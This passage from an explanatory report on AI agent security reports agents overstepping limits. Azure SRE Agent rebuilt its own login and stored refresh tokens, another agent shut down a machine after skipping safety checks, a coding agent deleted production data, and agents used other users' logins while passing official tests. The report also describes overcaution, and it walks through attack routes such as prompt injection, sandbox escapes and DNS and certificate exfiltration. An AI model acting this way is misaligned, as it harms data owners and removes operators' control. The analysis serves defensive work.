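### Flaws in the sandboxes themselves

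Even the container agent can read its two keys, although it only needs to use them. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in virtual machines, lets an agent use keys it cannot read. The developer stores the real keys on the host, and the agent sends its requests with a placeholder. A proxy on the host, a program that relays network traffic, replaces the placeholder with the real key before forwarding the request. An attacker who takes over the agent should then have no key to steal.

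The proxy gets the permitted destinations for each key from a kit, a packaged agent configuration that may come from a third party. When a developer approves a kit's request for a key, the product records the service and web domains the developer agreed to.

Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that the product never used the recorded domains. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), the software checked only that an approval existed for the service, and the proxy then sent the key to whatever domains the current version of the kit named. A kit could therefore obtain one honest approval and then, through a later update, have the developer's real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key sent to an attacker, according to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*.

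The developer saw no new prompt, and the log showed an allowed connection but not that it carried a key. All sandboxes on the machine share keys stored this way by default, so the loss extended beyond the sandbox that used the kit. A typical developer's GitHub key also gives write access to their code repositories.

Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. It had introduced the affected consent system in version 0.43.0 on 15 September. Kennedy demonstrated the problem with a dummy key and a server on his own machine, using one of the 13 built-in services that share the mechanism. Nobody had reported an attack by 1 December. Kennedy rated the severity 6.9 out of 10 on the newer version of the standard scale and Docker rated it 5.6, both medium. Their scores differ because they disagreed on whether to include harm to the account that the stolen key opens.

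The virtual machine worked as intended, since the real key never entered it. The weakness was in a trusted program outside the machine, which acted on instructions that a third party could change after the developer approved them.

Trusted programs outside the sandbox were also the problem in the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), published in July, describes ways past their sandboxes. In almost every case, the agent wrote something it was allowed to write, and a program outside the sandbox later loaded or ran it. Project folders are full of files that tell other programs how to build, test or open the code, so an agent with permission to write there can influence what those programs do outside the sandbox.

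The vendors fixed five of the seven findings in the series. Google downgraded the two that concerned Antigravity because it considered them difficult to exploit. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent's reach includes everything it writes that the host later trusts. They work for a company that sells monitoring for this problem, but the vendors' fixes support the individual findings.

Nanobot's sandbox blocked every sandboxing attack in the four-assistant tests. Pirch and colleagues conclude that a correctly built sandbox can stop every attack of this type and that the failures came from partial coverage. NemoClaw, for example, makes some paths read-only and stores credentials where the agent cannot directly reach them, but it still lets arbitrary tools register with the agent.

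The two sets of findings are compatible. Pirch and colleagues tried the most direct attacks and deliberately left out longer attack chains, while Cohen and colleagues looked for indirect routes through other programs. A good sandbox stops direct attacks, but whether it stops indirect ones depends on what the host does with the files and requests that leave the sandbox.

### Tasks, tools and users that share a context

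A sandbox around the whole agent does not isolate the agent's users or tasks from one another. Programs run in sequence on an ordinary computer pass results to one another only through explicit channels, whereas an agent's tools all share its context. If the framework also keeps several users' conversations in one session, a tool call for one user can draw on what another has said.

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) illustrates this with a laboratory whose students share one agent. One student asks the agent to remember that they will be away on Friday afternoon for a medical appointment. When another student later asks for a summary of who is available on Friday, the first student's private information may affect the answer, even though neither student has done anything wrong.

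An attacker makes the leak much more serious. The cross-user attack that worked on all four assistants could extract other people's complete sessions, and Pirch and colleagues describe it as very straightforward. In OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, a user could also alter another person's data and list the agent's other contacts. Nanobot blocked both. In all three assistants where the test applied, a malicious skill could read another skill's private log.

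*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the accidental form "unintentional cross-user contamination". *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often it exposes passwords and how often an agent then uses them. In AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps with 99 users, the researchers put 763 of the users' past logins into one shared store. In their main configuration, the software retrieved the five notes that best matched each task and added them to the agent's context.

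Those notes included someone else's login for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. When So and colleagues repeated the measurement for 54 combinations of note style, search method and number of notes, the share ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only dividing the store by user eliminated the exposure.

A login in the context does no damage until the agent uses it. So and colleagues therefore split the probability of harm into three factors:

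*P*(harm) = *P*(exposure) × *P*(use, given exposure) × *P*(change, given use)

Exposure means that another user's login enters the agent's context, use means that the agent acts in that user's account, and change means that the account is different afterwards. The product is exact if, as in AppWorld, the agent can get the login only from its context and can change the account only by using that login. The product still understates the damage, because it leaves out cases where the agent reads another user's mail but changes nothing.

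The second factor was small under ordinary retrieval. DeepSeek's model acted in the wrong account in none of 60 runs with one style of note and in three of 60 with another. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30 runs.

So and colleagues then built a stress test. They replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's valid login and presented it as a record from the user's earlier sessions. Each of seven models now used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in four to 15. For DeepSeek's model, which used the login 31 times and changed the account in ten of those runs, the formula gives

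1 × 31/35 × 10/31 = 10/35 ≈ 0.29

The test presents the wrong login in the most misleading way, so this result doesn't estimate how often such harm occurs in practice. When the user's own login was also present, DeepSeek's model used the wrong one in one run of 35 and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. But it isn't unusual for the user's own login to be missing. In the shared store, all the retrieved notes belonged to other people for 79.5% of the required apps.

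Ordinary testing can miss these errors. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another person's account, and in one of them it bought the requested earbuds with that person's saved card. Writing the owner's name into every note reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to one, although much of it returned when the name was wrong. So and colleagues recommend names as a second safeguard behind access control, not a substitute for it.

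Information can also leak between two tasks for the same person. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that obtains an administrator's credential while debugging a development database. Four days later, it still has the credential when it works on the live system. Benchmarks that clear the agent's memory after each task can't detect this.

OpenClaw gives each group chat its own session and starts a new one for every scheduled job, but by default all direct messages share a session. According to its documentation, this is fine for a single user, but operators should turn on isolation if several people can write to the agent. Isolation keeps one person's messages out of another's conversation, but it doesn't give them separate computers or accounts, so both still direct an agent that can open the same files and use the same keys.

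## Tool overreach: actions and permissions beyond the task

An agent in a sound sandbox can still do harm with the tools its operator gave it. In the invoice example, the narrow container hides the payroll files, but the agent holds a key to the accounting service that lets it do everything the employee may do there. Tool overreach usually has one of three causes: a tool accepts whatever arguments the model writes, a credential allows more than the task requires, or a third party supplies a tool that the operator has not examined.

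### Arguments that the model writes

Developers describe each tool to the model by its name, purpose and arguments. A hotel search tool might take only a city. Its developer expects a value like "Paris", but a framework will often pass the tool any text the model writes for the city, and an attacker who steers the model through prompt injection can choose that text.

In May 2026, Microsoft described two critical flaws of this kind that its researchers had found in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework. The company's developers had already fixed both.

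One flaw, CVE-2026-26030, was in a search tool. The researchers demonstrated it with a hotel-finding agent. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the tool drops the hotels in other cities and ranks the rest by how closely they match the request. To filter by city, Semantic Kernel inserted the city into a line of Python code and ran it. Text that was not a city name could therefore become part of the code.

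Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen this danger. Before running the line, the framework checked that it had the expected form and contained no names from a blocklist, and it removed Python's usual built-in functions. The researchers got past all of these protections. A blocklist works only if its author has thought of every dangerous expression, and Python offers many ways to write the same operation. With a single prompt, the researchers started the calculator on the computer running the agent, and an attacker could have started a harmful program instead.

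A Semantic Kernel agent was vulnerable only if it used the Python version of the framework and a search tool with the in-memory store and default settings, and if an attacker could get text into its input. Microsoft's fix, in version 1.39.4 for Python, relies mainly on allowlists of the few expressions and functions that a search filter may contain. This is safer than a blocklist, where a missing entry can let an attacker's code run, because an entry missing from an allowlist only makes a legitimate search fail.

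The other flaw, CVE-2026-25592, let an agent write files outside its sandbox. Semantic Kernel has a plugin that runs the agent's Python code in an isolated cloud environment, while helper functions on the host computer carry files in and out. In the .NET version, the developers had accidentally labelled the download function as a tool for the model. The model could then choose where on the host to save a file, and no code checked the location. An attacker who steered the agent could have placed a program in a Windows Startup folder, where it would run at sign-in.

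In both the Python and .NET versions, the upload function accepted any path on the host, so injected text could have made the agent copy keys or other sensitive files into the sandbox.

Microsoft removed the label from the download function in .NET version 1.71.0, so the model can no longer call it. When developers' own code calls it, the framework now checks the location against a list of permitted folders. Microsoft added similar checks for uploads, but developers have to turn them on. As in the Docker case, the sandbox worked and the weakness was in a trusted function outside it.

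Microsoft's researchers stress that the model behaved as designed in both cases, by turning a request into a tool call. They compare the flaws to those in early web applications that passed untrusted input straight into database queries. A tool that runs its argument as code has an ordinary programming fault, which developers can fix whatever the model does, even though prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. Microsoft advises developers to treat any argument the model can influence as if an attacker controlled it.

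Operators can't tell from an update whether someone exploited the flaw beforehand. Microsoft describes demonstrations, not attacks on customers, but it recommends that operators look for suspicious activity from before the update. If they find any, they should replace every credential the agent could reach.

The invoice agent's tool for entering totals could take only a supplier, an invoice number and an amount. Code inside the tool can reject an unknown supplier or an amount over €5,000. A general tool that sends any request to the accounting service would be quicker to build, but it would also let the agent change bank details. The narrow tool can still miss some mistakes. If the agent misreads €19,50 as €1,950, the amount is still under the limit.

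### Credentials that allow too much

Checking a tool's arguments helps little if the agent can obtain a credential and reach the service another way. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates incidents in cloud systems and can act on them. In an early test, it was preparing a proposed code change on GitHub when its access token expired. According to Microsoft, the agent read its own source code, reconstructed the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete a new login. It then saved the resulting tokens to its file system for later use.

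The software around the model should have fetched the credential and decided what the agent could do with it. The agent bypassed that software, although no attacker was involved. It was a mistaken agent, one that pursued its assigned goal past a limit its developers had intended but not enforced. The researcher also contributed by completing the login, presumably because the request looked like a routine step.

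Short-lived tokens are a standard safeguard because they limit how long a thief can use a stolen one, but they don't restrain an agent that can get new ones. The tokens the agent saved included a refresh token, which can be used to get new access tokens without another login. The development team reported the incident even though it reflects badly on its product, so there is little reason to doubt it. But it happened in one test, and the team gives no figure for how often its agent did anything similar.

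Some agents find powerful credentials without looking for them. NHI Management Group, which runs training on software credentials, describes an incident at PocketOS in which a coding agent found a token with excessive privileges and deleted the company's production data and backups. The incident began in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, but the token also worked on the live system. A service normally carries out a request that comes with a valid token, regardless of how the sender got the token.

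In other cases, the agent needs the permission but uses it in the wrong place. Developers often ask coding agents to summarize a change, attach screenshots and submit everything for review. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, identified more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organizations that had become public on GitHub this way. Glow sells security software for the computers that run such agents, so it benefits from the attention. Its finding still illustrates a limit of least privilege as developers usually apply it. An agent that submits code needs permission to upload, and that permission doesn't usually distinguish a private destination from a public one.

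### The missing configuration file

In November 2026, TechRadar reported that a coding assistant failed to find its configuration file during a routine code review, then read all the variables on the computer and leaked working passwords (Udinmwen, 2026, *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*). The headline also mentions tokens for a personnel system and says that the assistant had read entire configuration files across ten sessions. The incident seems to combine a simple mistake with excessive access.

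The evidence for this is thin because the headline relies on the assistant's own admission, and a language model can give a fluent but mistaken account of what it did earlier. A record of the tool calls or a log kept by the computer would be much better evidence of which passwords the assistant read and where they went. The headline and the summary also differ on whether it read configuration files or the computer's variables, though it may have read both.

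TechRadar tagged the story with NordLayer and its product AI Scout. A month earlier, *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) described AI Scout as a way for companies to see their employees' AI tools, prompts and agents in one place. The tags suggest, but don't prove, that NordLayer supplied the story. If it did, it had a commercial reason to publicize the leak.

The mechanism is still credible because, in experiments by Li and colleagues, coding agents could read another process's environment variables, and some printed the secret they found. The November story is best read as a plausible example of that weakness, not independent proof of it.

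### Skills, MCP servers and other people's tools

Skills and MCP servers let third parties add to what an agent can do. A user who installs a skill may expect the agent to follow it step by step, which Pirch and colleagues call a common misconception. The skill is only guidance, and the model still chooses each tool call.

Suppose the employee in the accounts department installs a skill for entering supplier invoices. Its instructions are to read each invoice, find the total and submit it. For an ordinary PDF, the agent might call the file reader and then the accounting tool. For a scanned page that the file reader can't handle, it might run a conversion program through the shell or send the page to a website. Either choice is consistent with the skill's instructions. She therefore couldn't learn which tools the agent will use by reading the skill before installing it, or find out what it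 does with a scanned invoice by testing it on ten ordinary ones.

Some skills also include their own programs, so a reviewer has to examine code as well as instructions. Pirch and colleagues note that a malicious skill can replace a trusted tool with a different program, which the agent still calls by the tool's usual name. To prevent this, they propose that the framework keep a fixed list of tools, record where each came from, check the arguments and decide which tools the agent may call in each context.

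There are too many skills to inspect closely. Marketplaces offered more than a million by May 2026, according to Pirch and colleagues. In February, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal had documented hundreds of malicious ones. These counts don't give a meaningful rate of malicious skills, because they come from different dates and perhaps different marketplaces. The risk to users also depends on how many people install each malicious skill.

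OpenClaw's more than 100 CVEs are a separate problem because they are flaws in the assistant's own code. The count is also a poor basis for comparing OpenClaw with a less popular assistant, because more people look for flaws in a popular project. Users can fix known flaws by updating OpenClaw, but an update doesn't make an already installed skill trustworthy.

MCP servers raise a similar problem because they can change after the operator connects them. The Azure SRE Agent team found that a server could expand what it offered without notice, and that the protocol had no way to detect this. The team has since closed the gap in its own product. Docker's kits had the same weakness because the developer approved one version and the software later trusted another.

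A project can also include MCP settings. *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* (Maher, 2026) summarizes research by the monitoring company Datadog on projects that can influence a coding agent before the user types anything. In Codex, one way to do this was through the project's MCP configuration. Opening someone else's project may therefore mean trusting its tools as well as its code.

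A server that connects to an outside service usually needs a credential for it, and developers often store these credentials in plain configuration files. They do this partly because they follow quickstart guides with instructions to paste credentials directly into these files. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, counted 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related files on public GitHub pages and verified that 2,117 of them, about 9%, were valid.

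Central services that host many servers are larger targets. A single flaw in Smithery's registry exposed tokens with excessive privileges and would have let an attacker run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers, according to NHI Management Group's training material. The group advises that the user's own software hold each credential and supply it only when a request needs it.

Tools from well-known suppliers can carry this risk too. In 2025, a hacker compromised the official extension that connects Amazon's Q coding assistant to a popular code editor. Fortune (2025) reported that the hacker planted instructions for Q to wipe users' local files and disrupt their cloud systems. Users of the compromised version received these instructions with it.

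### Permission lists

One remedy is a permission system like the one on mobile phones, where an app declares what it needs to access, such as the camera or the user's location, and the user accepts or refuses. Pirch and colleagues propose a similar system for agents, in which each skill declares its permissions and the framework enforces them at every tool call. A weather skill would have no access to private email, for example, and a skill for summarizing text could not send anything over the network without explicit permission.

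Existing lists are much coarser. IronClaw, a security-focused assistant, has four permissions for its sandboxed tools, including reading files in the working folder and calling other tools. These are easy to understand, but they can't express a rule like "read this morning's invoices and nothing else".

The category names can also mislead, because "write files" sounds less serious than "run programs" and gives users no reason to suspect that many files contain settings or instructions that another program later executes. NVIDIA warns that an attacker who can write such files may be able to run code even if the agent has no command-line tool, and it recommends strict limits on where agents may write.

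Finer categories would solve part of the problem but give users more decisions to make. Someone who installs ten skills with 15 permissions each would have to make 150 decisions, many of them about technical matters. Pirch and colleagues expect agent permissions to have the same problems as phone permissions. Users would tire of the requests and grant too much, and malicious skills could exploit both tendencies. They base this on experience with phones, not on measurements of people using agents.

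Leaving the decision to the model avoids the requests but gives erratic results. *Phishing the agent*, by the identity-management company Okta, describes tests of OpenClaw agents with several underlying models. Some agents revealed secrets from prompts or configuration files, and one was so cautious that it refused to answer basic questions.

### What approval costs

An approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse a single action just before the agent takes it. This gives the user more information than a permission list does, but it interrupts them. Claude Code, for example, requests approval before it runs shell commands, and the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again", as TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) explains. The option is a sensible response to approval fatigue, but it has unexpectedly leaked credentials.

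Claude Code recorded a user's approval of a command by saving the command, often word for word, in a settings file in the project folder. Some commands contained passwords or keys, and developers exposed these secrets when they published the folder with their code.

The security company Apiiro found more than 104,000 copies of the settings file in public code repositories. InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Ars Technica, gives 1,122 as the number of copies with real secrets, or about 1%. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets. Another company, GitGuardian, counted 31,088 unique secrets, of which 5,343 still worked when it found them. Apiiro found 2,539 secrets once it included project histories and other files, about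 a twelfth of GitGuardian's total, so the two companies probably searched different material or defined a secret differently. Both counts are too high to be explained by a few careless users.

According to InternetUA, Apiiro examined 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code saved complete approved commands in the project by default. Anthropic's documentation advised developers not to publish the file containing these commands, but the software did not automatically exclude it from the repository. Users had reported the problem as early as August 2025, and many reports were closed without a fix. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code's development, responded that the team was considering changes to the permissions and a built-in scan for secrets.

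Saving the whole command follows the principle of least privilege, because permission to repeat one exact command is narrower than permission to use the shell. But the permission record then needs as much protection as any secrets in the command.

Approval also uses up the time that an agent is meant to save. In production, Azure SRE Agent can read freely, needs a person's approval before it changes anything, and can't delete at all. Its engineers consider this safe but crude, and complain that a person who must approve every meaningful action is still operating the system "one click at a time".

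They also found that you can't tell from a command's wording whether it is safe. Restarting a disposable test machine is routine, but the same command could cause an outage on a machine that customers depend on. The engineers therefore want the decision to run a command to depend on the operation, its target and the evidence that it is appropriate.

The concern with evidence comes from an earlier failure, in which an agent was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine and releasing its resources. It had finished three when the logging service failed. The agent then recalled a similar case in which the action had been safe, and went ahead. It had permission to shut the machine down, so a narrower credential would have helped only if it also depended on the checks. The approval policy did not stop the agent because it did not cover the path the agent used.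 An approval prompt protects the user only if every route to the action triggers it and the agent waits for the answer.

### The accounting service

Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* that agents built into customer databases and project trackers often run on employees' own credentials. The invoice agent also uses an employee's credentials to access the accounting service. Its task is to enter totals, but it may also be able to do anything else the employee can, such as change a supplier's bank details, delete old entries or export the customer list.

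Suppose the agent makes four tool calls for each of this morning's 40 invoices, and only one of the four changes anything in the accounts. Four possible settings have these effects:

| Setting | Prompts this morning | What the agent can do in the accounts without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every tool call | 160 | Nothing |
| Ask before every change | 40 | Read everything the employee can read |
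| Ask once, then never again for this service | 1 | Everything the employee may do |
| Allow only draft entries for known suppliers, up to €5,000 | 0 | Enter drafts within those limits, including false ones |

If every tool call triggers a prompt, three quarters of the prompts concern steps that change nothing, which is likely to train the employee to click without reading. The second setting is more reasonable. If she spends 30 seconds comparing each total with its invoice, the checks take 20 minutes, perhaps as long as typing the totals herself. If she properly checks only one prompt in four, chosen at random, she has a 75% chance of missing a single false total.

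The draft setting adds no prompts for her, and it rules out the worst outcomes, such as a payment to an attacker's account. It doesn't guarantee correct totals, so someone still has to review the drafts before the company pays. That person can review all 40 together and concentrate on unusual amounts.

This setting works best if the accounting service can issue a key that only creates drafts. If the service only issues full-access keys, the framework's developer can build the same limits into the tool. However, the key would still allow full access to the account, and any other tool that can read the key, including the shell, could use it without those limits.

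## Network access: outgoing data and local services

An attacker who gets an agent to read a private file still needs a way to send the contents off the computer, and a network connection provides one. It also lets the agent reach other programs on the same machine or internal network, some of which accept any connection from that machine or network without authentication.

### The lethal trifecta

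*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker uses prompt injection to make the agent collect the data and send it out in a message or web request.

This attack fails if any one of the three is missing, but other harm is still possible. An agent with no network access can still follow a planted instruction to delete files. An agent can also leak data by mistake, without any untrusted content, as happened when coding agents published developers' internal images.

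A single tool can supply all three capabilities. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read public issues, which anyone can write, open private repositories, and publish proposed changes. Other agents gain all three when users connect tools from different suppliers, and then no single supplier can fix the problem. Willison lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, in which researchers had found leaks of this kind. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, which doesn't make the model less likely to follow planted instructions.

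Coding agents can have all three capabilities from the start. One of Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes PromptArmor's 2025 demonstration of an attack on Google's Antigravity. Hidden text in an online integration guide led the agent to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace. The agent then sent them out by having a browser sub-agent visit a malicious site.

Some vendors sell filters that try to detect planted instructions. Willison distrusts claims that these catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. Suppose an attacker sends the invoice agent *n* poisoned invoices, and the filter misses each one independently with a probability of 5%. The chance that at least one gets through is

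1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 40 invoices, the result is 87%. But real attempts are not independent. Identical copies would tend to fail together, while an attacker who learns from each failure could have a better chance than the formula gives.

*Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article by Ross McKerchar for the security company Sophos, describes a broader rule called the Agents Rule of Two. It allows an agent to do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change anything outside itself, which covers damage as well as leaks. McKerchar doubts that the most useful agents can comply, because people want agents that read their data, understand outside information and act on both.

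He also acknowledges that the best-known attacks are still mostly research demonstrations. Google's study of a large archive of public web pages did find 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025, but without the underlying counts, we can't tell how often a working agent encounters one.

### A destination check that covers one tool

Egress control restricts where a program may send data over the network. Li and colleagues tested whether three coding agents had such a control by having each try to fetch a page from an internal host, a computer on the same private network. As in their file experiment, they tried both each product's own tool and the shell, in scripted and real-model runs.

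| Product | Built-in fetch tool (scripted) | Shell command (scripted) | Real-model runs that reached the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | None | Reaches the host | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini CLI | Checks the host | Reaches the host | 1 of 5 |
| Claude Code | Checks the host | Reaches the host | 0 of 5, with no attempt |

The scripted runs showed that two of the products check a request's destination in their fetch tools, but a shell command in the same agent bypasses the check.

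The differences between the real-model runs are harder to interpret. All three products used the same model, so Li and colleagues think the cause is probably the system prompt, selection of tools and tool descriptions that each product gives it. Codex CLI has no fetch tool, for instance, so its model uses the shell. The researchers did not test these factors separately. They also stress that Claude Code's zero reflects the actions the model chose, not a block imposed by the software.

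With five runs each, the numbers can't rank Gemini CLI and Claude Code, because their 95% Wilson intervals overlap widely.

The test containers had no route to the internet, so the experiment did not show data being sent to an outside server. Internal hosts are a risk even without internet access. Many cloud computers can reach a metadata service, an internal address that gives programs information about the machine, sometimes including credentials. Li and colleagues warn that an agent's shell can reach such services by default.

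As with file access, the remedy is to apply the rule to the whole process. They also recommend checking the destination when the connection opens. Checking only the web address is not enough, because a domain's owner can change which computer its name points to. They put egress control in their lowest priority group, but rank problems by the number of missing or altered mechanisms, not by the harm each could cause.

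### Services on the same machine

Many developer tools run a small server that accepts connections only from the same computer, through the localhost address. Developers often assume this is enough protection and don't require a login. An agent that browses the web undermines that assumption, because the websites it visits can run code in a browser on the same computer.

In June 2026, Microsoft described an attack of this kind, which it named AutoJack, on AutoGen Studio. This is a prototyping interface for AutoGen, the company's framework for systems with several agents. A development version included a local service for starting MCP servers, with three weaknesses:

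- It relied on a check that the connection came from a local page, which a page opened by an agent's browser on the same machine could pass.
- It required no login, even if the developer had turned on authentication for the rest of the application. The general login check skipped this service on the assumption that the service would do its own.
- It ran whatever program the connection request named, without checking that the program was an MCP server.

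Together, these let a malicious web page start a program under the developer's account as soon as a browsing agent opened the page. Microsoft's researchers demonstrated this by starting the calculator through an agent that summarizes web pages.

Microsoft does not fully explain the first weakness. A browser normally reports which site a page came from, whether a person or an agent opened it, so it is unclear why the check accepted an outside page. The researchers did show the full chain working, but only on one workstation.

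The affected service was never in a released package. Microsoft inspected version 0.4.2.2, the current release on the Python Package Index, and found that it did not contain the service. Only developers who built AutoGen Studio from its main source code during a limited period were exposed. The maintainers have since applied the normal login check to the service and stopped it from taking the program's name from the connection request.

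Once the model had opened the page, a script in the page connected to the local service, so the model did not have to follow a planted instruction. Microsoft notes that its injection detector might catch text that steers an agent to such a page, but does not intercept the script. A filter on outgoing traffic would also miss the connection, which stays inside the machine.

Microsoft recommends requiring a login for sensitive local services and running the agent's browser under a different user account, in a container or in a virtual machine. A container or virtual machine with its own network is the stronger choice because, on most systems, a different user account can still connect to the same localhost services. A separate account mainly limits what the agent can do with files.

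### What an allowlist can control

An egress allowlist names the destinations a program may contact and blocks the rest. Vercel Sandbox, a cloud service that runs code in small virtual machines, has three network settings. According to Vercel, the default gives unrestricted internet access, the strictest setting blocks all outgoing traffic, and the third permits only the domains the operator lists. The operator can change the setting while the sandbox runs. Vercel suggests allowing full access while the agent installs software, then restricting it before untrusted code runs.

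McKerchar writes that comprehensive egress controls can remove the lethal trifecta entirely, but that strict allowlists conflict with the purpose of many agents. For example, a research agent that can visit only 20 approved websites can't do much research. Someone also has to update the list for every new service, across every agent the company runs.

The list has to cover domain name system (DNS) lookups as well as ordinary web requests. A program usually looks up a website's address through DNS before contacting it, and the name it looks up can carry data. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* explains that the company's firewall applies the same domain rules to these lookups.

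Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, allowed outgoing DNS queries in its sandbox mode, according to VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*. The security company BeyondTrust reported this in September 2025. Amazon introduced a fix in November, withdrew it, and later decided to change the documentation instead. It now recommends a different mode to customers who need full control over traffic.

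Even a complete network filter can't prevent an agent from leaking data through an approved service. An agent allowed to use a chat service, for example, can send someone private data in a message. In the tests on four assistants, NemoClaw's network filter blocked a request to an arbitrary web address but did not stop an unsolicited message. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* reports that Lasso Security researchers later showed that attackers could use NemoClaw's approved connections and trusted tools to steal credentials. Lasso Security describes the isolation beneath NemoClaw's network rules as robust, so a stronger sandbox would not necessarily have helped.

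### The flaw in Vercel's filter

In October 2026, the security startup AIR published a way around Vercel Sandbox's allowlist. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the flaw involved digital certificates, which servers use to prove their identity. An agent could send an approved server a specially made certificate that could cause the server to contact an attacker's server and pass on information. The sandbox itself never connected to the attacker's server, so only permitted traffic passed through its filter.

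Vercel's response is known only through AIR, whose co-founder, Niv Hoffman, said Vercel had asked for time to develop a patch but did not yet know how to make one. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment. There was no fix as of 13 October. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw but could not rule it out, and Hoffman said it appeared to have existed for a long time.

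If so, the flaw was probably already there during Vercel's public hacking challenge in August. Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026) reports that the company offered up to $50,000 for each flaw, including ways past the network firewall, between 18 August and 1 September. Vercel warned in its announcement that an agent needs only "one network path the security model failed to account for", and a two-week challenge can't show that no such path remains.

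Vercel's firewall, much like Docker's proxy, can also add credentials to requests after they leave the sandbox. This protects the credentials from the certificate flaw, because the agent never holds them, but it doesn't protect files and other data inside the sandbox. The component that adds the credentials must also be secure, and Docker's proxy had a flaw. For the Docker flaw, SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to install the update and review the approvals they granted earlier.

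### An allowlist for the invoice agent

A strict allowlist suits the invoice agent because it needs only two destinations, the accounting service and the model's provider. Suppose the employee's company allows only those two, and the filter correctly handles all traffic from every program the agent runs, including DNS lookups.

| Possible event | Does the allowlist prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The agent sends payroll files to an unknown website | Yes |
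| The agent opens a link in a supplier's PDF | Yes |
| The agent connects to another program on the employee's computer | Only if the filter also covers local connections |
| The agent changes a supplier's bank details in the accounting service | No |
| The agent copies private data into an invoice comment that the supplier can see | No |
| The agent enters a false total | No |
| The agent includes a private file in the context it sends to the model's provider | No |

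The list is worth having because it blocks the simplest forms of theft, but it doesn't prevent misuse of the accounting service. A rule based on domain names also can't distinguish the company's account from another customer's if both use the same address. The filter would have to inspect the request itself to tell them apart.

The list of permitted destinations may also grow. If 60 suppliers start sending links to their own websites instead of PDFs, the company could add all 60 sites, bringing the total from two to 62. An attacker might plant instructions on any of the new sites or use it to get data out. If a separate program downloaded the invoices into the agent's folder, the list could stay at two, but the agent would still read whatever text the suppliers had put in the invoices.

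## Opaque memory: what agents store and later act on

If the invoice agent saves some of the text it reads, a sentence in one supplier's invoice can affect the entries it makes weeks later. Users want an agent to remember things so they don't have to repeat their preferences. But common designs store the text without its provenance, the record of where it came from.

### Four forms of memory

The context is the shortest-lived form of memory, since the framework rebuilds it for each step. Session history lasts longer. It holds the messages and tool results of one conversation, and the framework sends them back to the model as the conversation continues.

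Note files carry information from one session to the next. They are ordinary text files with facts, preferences and instructions, and both the user and the agent can usually write to them. The four assistants that Pirch and colleagues studied keep several such files and store long-term lessons separately from daily observations.

The fourth form is a searchable database of past text. Many of these databases store each passage with a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a search can find a relevant passage even if its wording differs from the query.

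Wei sorted the 70 agent projects by their main way of managing context and memory:

| Main design | Projects | Share | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | 3 | 4% | Relies on the text in the current prompt |
| Summaries | 4 | 6% | A model condenses older text |
| Files | 16 | 23% | The agent keeps text on disk |
| Vector database | 7 | 10% | Software searches past text by meaning |
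| Hierarchical | 12 | 17% | Several layers of memory |
| Hybrid | 19 | 27% | A mixture of methods, as in OpenClaw |
| Enterprise | 9 | 13% | Wei's category for Claude Code, among others |

The table lists each project only once, so it undercounts those that use files. Wei also reports file storage in 85% of the 13 projects where a coordinating agent directs workers, and in 78% of the nine with nested sub-agents. Together, those two groups have 18 projects that keep memory in files, more than the 16 in the table. Agents that divide up work have to pass partial results to one another, and a file is a simple way to do it.

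### One note from writing to deletion

Suppose a supplier's invoice for a special order asks the customer to record the pre-tax amount for that order. The invoice agent does so, and saves a note that amounts should be entered before tax. This involves no attack, and the supplier's request was reasonable.

| Step | What happens | What the employee can see | What the framework typically checks |
|---|---|---|---|
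| Written | The agent or its memory software saves the note | Perhaps a tool call, depending on her chat channel and settings | Whether the agent may write to that location |
| Summarised | A model condenses the note with other text | The new version, if it is in a readable file | Nothing about what the summary left out |
| Stored | The note stays in a file or database | A text file, if she knows where to look | The permissions of her own account |
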